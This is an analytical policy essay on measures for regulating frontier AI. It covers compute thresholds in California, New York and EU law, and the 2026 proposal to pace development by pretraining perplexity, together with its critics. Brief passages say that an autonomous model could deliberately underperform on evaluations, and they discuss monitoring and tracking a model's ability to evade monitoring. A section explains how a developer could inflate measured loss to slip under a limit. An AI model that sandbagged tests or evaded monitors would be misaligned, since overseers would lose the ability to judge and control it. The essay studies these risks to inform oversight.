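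There is a good case that a poor legal measure is better than none. Computation is a crude guide to danger, but regulators can use a rule based on it to decide which companies to question, and the answers can help them find a better measure. Early thermometers were useful in the same way. Waiting for a better measure also leaves companies to choose their own. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, accept part of this argument. They think developers should probably run evaluations even where their assumptions are doubtful, as long as nobody uses the results to argue that a system is safe.

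That condition is hard to keep. Estimated kidney function and value at risk both began as aids to judgement, and did most of their harm after rules made them binding.

A threshold that triggers a duty to report is much less risky than one that declares a model safe. A mistaken reporting threshold makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork and lets others escape scrutiny for a time, but with a mistaken safety threshold, a company can release a dangerous model and cite its passing score. Today's compute thresholds only trigger duties, though a company just below one might present the absence of duties as evidence that its model is harmless.

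The case for early action is limited because even a reporting threshold becomes harder to change as other rules copy it. New York's law, which has not taken effect, already depends on California's definition.

### Reviews and amendments

California's Department of Technology must report by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether SB 53's definitions are still appropriate, but it can only recommend changes. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions by regulation.

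The earlier cases suggest that review achieves little when the reviewers cannot change the measure. American officials reviewed the poverty line repeatedly, but its main faults remained. The World Bank's evaluators criticised the Doing Business ranking 13 years before it ended. National accounts and the kilogram fared better because the bodies that reviewed them could also change them.

Legislators could give reviews more force by making a threshold expire unless they renew it. But a deadlocked legislature might then leave no threshold, and a company planning a long training run would not know which rules would apply when the run finished.

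Letting a regulator amend the threshold avoids the deadlock. The European Commission has this power, and its changes take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators. Replacing computation altogether would probably need a new law, since the Commission can change the level of the threshold but not remove it.

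The Commission's power to revise the threshold has not led to a change so far. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. An internal note in February 2026 made a review of the threshold one of the year's priorities and postponed work on the wider criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission had still not committed to a change, and in July the threshold was still 10²⁵.

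This delay is short compared with the 19 years between the first article against value at risk and the Basel Committee's decision to replace it. The drawback is similar, though, because a regulator that can change a number by itself becomes the obvious target for lobbying. France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold to relieve their own companies. A higher threshold may well be right, but the same governments would have asked for it even if it were wrong. Requiring the regulator to publish its evidence for any change, including which models would no longer be covered, would make it easier to judge whether the change is right, but it would also slow the regulator down.

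### Using several measures

A regulator could rely less on computation by adding other measures. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a proposal from the Commission's Joint Research Centre to count a model's users, since even a moderately capable model could do widespread harm if hundreds of millions of people rely on it.

How a regulator combines measures matters as much as which ones it picks. Suppose two measures each miss 20% of the models that deserve scrutiny and wrongly flag 10% of the rest, and their errors are unrelated.

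| Rule | Models it wrongly misses | Models it wrongly catches |
|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 20% | 10% |
| Covers a model if either measure is high | 4% | 19% |
| Covers a model only if both are high | 36% | 1% |

California's main duties apply only to developers that exceed thresholds for both computation and revenue. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales would be exempt, however capable its model. Legislators accepted this to protect small companies, but revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do.

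The "either" pattern misses much less, but it gives 36 people more models to examine. The gain is also smaller than the table shows if the errors are related, as when two benchmarks use the same kind of question. The number of users does add different information, but only the company can count them, and only after release, when the risks that evaluators want to catch beforehand are already present.

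### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts check the reasoning. In a typical evaluation, the developer lists ways a model could cause harm, designs safer proxy tasks that require similar abilities, and tries to get the model to perform them. If the model fails, the developer concludes that the danger is low.

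Proxy tasks can rule out dangerous models only if the developer has thought of every important route to harm, has drawn out the model's full ability, and has chosen tasks that any dangerous model would pass. The last condition is easy to get wrong. If a proxy task requires a model to break into a practice network by one method, a model that knows only a different method will fail the task but still be able to break into real networks.

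Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps justify these assumptions where the danger is a person misusing the model, because testers can try what a criminal would try on versions without safety training. They see no way to justify them for a model that might cause harm by itself, since it could find routes that people haven't considered or deliberately do badly on the test. For future models, developers must also assume that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous ability does.

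Declaring a measure's weaknesses does not by itself stop people from relying on it, as the history of value at risk shows. Banks and regulators went on relying on the models after the Basel Committee had listed their weaknesses, and only the multiplier of three gave the list some effect. Barnett and Thiergart propose a far heavier consequence. They would stop the development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions very probably hold, and they acknowledge that some do not meet that standard. This would halt much of the most advanced work. People who think the danger is great enough will find that reasonable, but few legislators have been willing to go that far.

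The Code of Practice contains a milder version, which requires companies to add a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability. The company decides how large the margin should be. An outside reviewer could challenge that choice only if the company had stated the assumptions behind it, so publication would help even without a halt. Some details would have to stay confidential, because a list of untested routes to harm would also help an attacker.

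### Running old and new measures together

When a regulator changes its measure, it can't compare new results with old ones unless someone has applied both measures to the same cases. Using both produces evidence but doesn't force anyone to act on it. The US Census Bureau publishes two poverty measures, so people could see that child poverty fell on one and rose on the other between 2019 and 2021, but the government still uses the old poverty line to decide who gets benefits.

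The method is easier to use with AI models than with families, because a developer that has kept an old model can run a new test on it at any time. But it requires many models, and Costa put the number needed to link MMLU to its successor at more than 20. Tests that require human experts cost much more to repeat, and the Code suggests that evaluators of most risks need at least 20 business days for one round.

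Compute thresholds are a good place to start. For two years, regulators could collect both the training computation and a common set of test results for models above and below the threshold. They would then know how many capable models the threshold misses and how many weak ones it catches, which nobody now knows. Companies would object to reporting on models that the law does not cover, and a voluntary scheme would attract the companies with the least to hide. The regulator would also need to set a date for dropping the weaker measure, because otherwise both would stay in use.

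### A right of challenge

The chairs of the Code asked for a quick and reliable way for developers to contest the presumption that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The Act already lets a developer argue, when notifying the Commission, that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. A better procedure would correct some of the threshold's errors without changing it for every developer.

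Companies would use such a right only to get out of the rules, and developers are not eager to report a model that should be covered but isn't. For those cases, the Act relies on a panel of independent scientists, which can alert the Commission to a model below the threshold. The Commission can then decide to include it. The panel needs evidence to support an alert, but most of it belongs to the company.

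The race term was removed from the kidney formula only after patients and doctors campaigned against it, which shows why people outside the regulated industry need a way to object. A patient can ask how a laboratory calculated an estimate, but members of the public usually can't tell that a faulty evaluation has put them at risk of a cyberattack or an engineered disease.

Outside evaluators are the nearest substitute, and the Code gives them some protection. Companies that sign must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. The companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can't normally delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. This access could produce the kind of evidence that overturned the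 old value for the speed of light, which came from people who did not share the first measurer's method or interests.

Independence is hard to secure in such a small field. One person who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works for the California agency that receives companies' incident reports. The Code also lets each company choose its own evaluators, using selection criteria that the company writes and publishes.

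## Perplexity as a proposed limit on AI development

A computation threshold does not account for gains in training efficiency. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wants AI companies to compare their models by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, and to agree on perplexity limits that none of them would cross until they can monitor AI better. No law or agreement uses the measure yet.

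### From predictions to a score

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Perplexity reflects only the pretraining stage.

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how perplexity is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, so it is zero when the probability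 is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The average loss over a whole text is the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. Perplexity is the exponential of that average.

Suppose a model gives the right tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, in units called nats. Their average is 0.77, which gives a perplexity of 2.15. The model did as well as if it had chosen each token from 2.15 equally likely ones.

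Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that the total loss is the smallest size to which someone with the model could compress the text and still recover it exactly. This is why Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor.

### One passage with two scores

The total loss depends only on how well the model predicts the text, but the average also depends on how many tokens the text contains. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,300 nats. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,600, the first model scores 1.0 nats per token and the second scores 0.81, so the second looks better.

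A common limit in these units would treat the two companies differently. If both had to stop at 0.75 nats per token, the company with 1,300 tokens could continue until its total loss fell to 975 nats, while the company with 1,600 would have to stop at 1,200, with a worse model.

Counting per byte solves this. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an English letter usually takes one. If the passage is 5,200 bytes long, both models score 0.25 nats per byte, because the tokenizer doesn't change the passage's length in bytes.

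On the day of the proposal, David Manheim pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees quickly answered that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The adjustment is easy, but Manheim thought that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave others to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

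The choice of tokenizer may also affect comparisons among OpenAI's own models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz on Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer splits text into fewer tokens, uncorrected scores would hide part of the progress since GPT-4.

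### OpenAI's figures and the proposed limits

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Pachocki links some of the values to new abilities. The second column of the table shows each value as the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to the right token.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | Model | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
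|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Later models | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | One of these later models | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Future models | Further transformative abilities, which he can't predict |

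*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 takes five to six months. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

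Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One example he gave of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* that Pachocki did not set the limit or the milestone, or say who would check that companies complied.

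There is a good case for using perplexity to limit AI development. METR's time horizon reached its ceiling within about 14 months, but log-perplexity has continued to distinguish between OpenAI's models for four years. Log-perplexity also reflects gains in efficiency. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, according to the Chinese report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). Some of the models below that threshold advanced the frontier.

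Pachocki's main argument is that surprising new abilities come mostly from progress in compression, and that this will remain true no matter how much of the research AI does. An evaluation can only detect an ability that somebody thought to test for. If Pachocki is right, a limit on loss would also hold back abilities that nobody has thought of.

But Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Whoever chose a limit would have to look at a curve and judge where the danger begins, much as the WHO's committee did with body mass index.

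### Equal loss and unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from the first Claude model to three unreleased models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data. Measuring loss per byte can't fix that, since repetitive code is easier to predict than varied code.

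Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared the losses OpenAI had published with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal index of general ability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the scores.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
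| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The index is Anthropic's, so it isn't neutral evidence, but OpenAI's figures independently support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training. This is hard to reconcile with Pachocki's view that compression is the main source of new abilities, unless the abilities of those years were less surprising than those that followed in 2026.

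Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where he thinks models are more likely to pick up unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another of Kaplan's concerns, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train models. Models' abilities might then jump when the limit was lifted.

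Kaplan proposed tracking three quantities alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer than loss to what people fear, but they are harder to measure, and companies have no shared way to measure any of them. Kaplan also suggested a role for outside evaluators, which Pachocki's proposal lacks.

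### How much a limit would slow progress

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how much models improve when their perplexity stays the same. He used models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, so he could measure their loss himself. He collected 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and scored their base versions on text written after all of them had finished training, correcting for their different tokenizers.

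Ivanov then fitted a linear regression that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its loss and its release date. The fit was close (R² = 0.90). Among models with the same loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so the yearly gain at equal loss was 52% of that rate (interval 35% to 75%).

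If that holds for the leading companies, a year under a fixed limit would produce about as much progress as six or seven months without one. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, but that this may still be worthwhile.

He calls the transfer to the leading companies' closed models "far from given", and there are reasons to expect a smaller slowdown. The 19 models were built when there was no limit. Under a limit, companies would move money and staff into reinforcement learning, which would probably speed up progress at a fixed loss. The release date in his calculation also reflects everything else that changed over those 18 months, including any extra training on the kinds of test the index uses.

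Ivanov's results do answer one doubt about OpenAI's curve. Ord had pointed out that OpenAI measured loss on code, and that recent models train on more code. Ivanov got much the same result from code, web pages and a mixture of other text.

### Raising the score on purpose

A limit on loss would give companies a reason to make their models look worse. Ivanov's example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

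A company wouldn't need to go that far. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives each of these a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The loss on such a token is 69 nats, which adds about 0.07 to the average. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then have a measured loss of 0.76 and appear a whole step behind on Pachocki's scale.

An outsider could not detect the trick from the average loss, but would find it at once from the loss on each token. Subtler changes to the training data would be harder to catch, and Kaplan thinks companies could use such methods at almost no cost. Manheim accepts that deliberate sabotage is easy, but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to manipulate.

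In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judge a perplexity limit easier to cheat than it looks, but harder to cheat than a rule that relies on a company's written argument that its model is safe. They examined a simple version, in which companies would train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months, and thought it good but not as good as other ways of slowing AI development. One alternative that critics prefer is a cap on computation, which existing laws already use as a measure.

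### Resemblances to earlier measures

Perplexity has the kind of sponsor that helped some earlier measures spread. Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Altman also connected it to a White House accord under which the companies had agreed to set safety standards, so the measure could become part of official rules.

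Companies would also score themselves, as banks do with their own value-at-risk models. They have a legitimate reason to keep the test text private, because a model trained on it will predict it too well, but this means nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. An AI company would gain if its model appeared to predict worse than it does, just as a bank gains when its model underestimates risk.

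No finished alternative to perplexity is available either. Eight days after the proposal, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but had not named a concrete one. Kaplan has since named quantities to measure, but not instruments that other companies could use to measure them. Orshansky built the poverty line on food because food was the only item with an accepted standard. Loss is attractive for a similar reason, since every company already calculates it.

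Like Kuznets and Orshansky, Pachocki listed his measure's weaknesses himself. According to Larsen and colleagues, he said that loss is hard to compare across companies, is far removed from any test that people could act on, and does not capture progress made outside pretraining. He also said that nobody knows how low loss can fall. It cannot reach zero, because some of any text is unpredictable.

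Prestige has not reduced the checking so far. Manheim objected on the same day. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, argued a day later that a model's ability to compress text is weak evidence of what it will do with access to other systems. Ivanov had an estimate from his own data after eight days, and Kaplan published a competitor's figures after twelve. By contrast, the article that showed value at risk's best-known fault appeared three years after J.P. Morgan's release, when the Basel Committee had already written the measure into the rules.

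Some of these critics have interests of their own. An unadjusted limit per token would have stopped Anthropic sooner than OpenAI, and the index that Kaplan used to show the weakness of loss belongs to his company. This is still a better situation than when banks and their supervisors discussed the banks' models, because here two competitors have reasons to expose each other's mistakes.

Changing the measure would be easy now. OpenAI and Anthropic could rescore the models they have kept on the same newly written text, measuring perplexity per byte, with an outside evaluator running the test. The change would be harder once several companies had accepted a limit in today's units, because each would want to know whether a new unit made its limit looser or tighter before agreeing.
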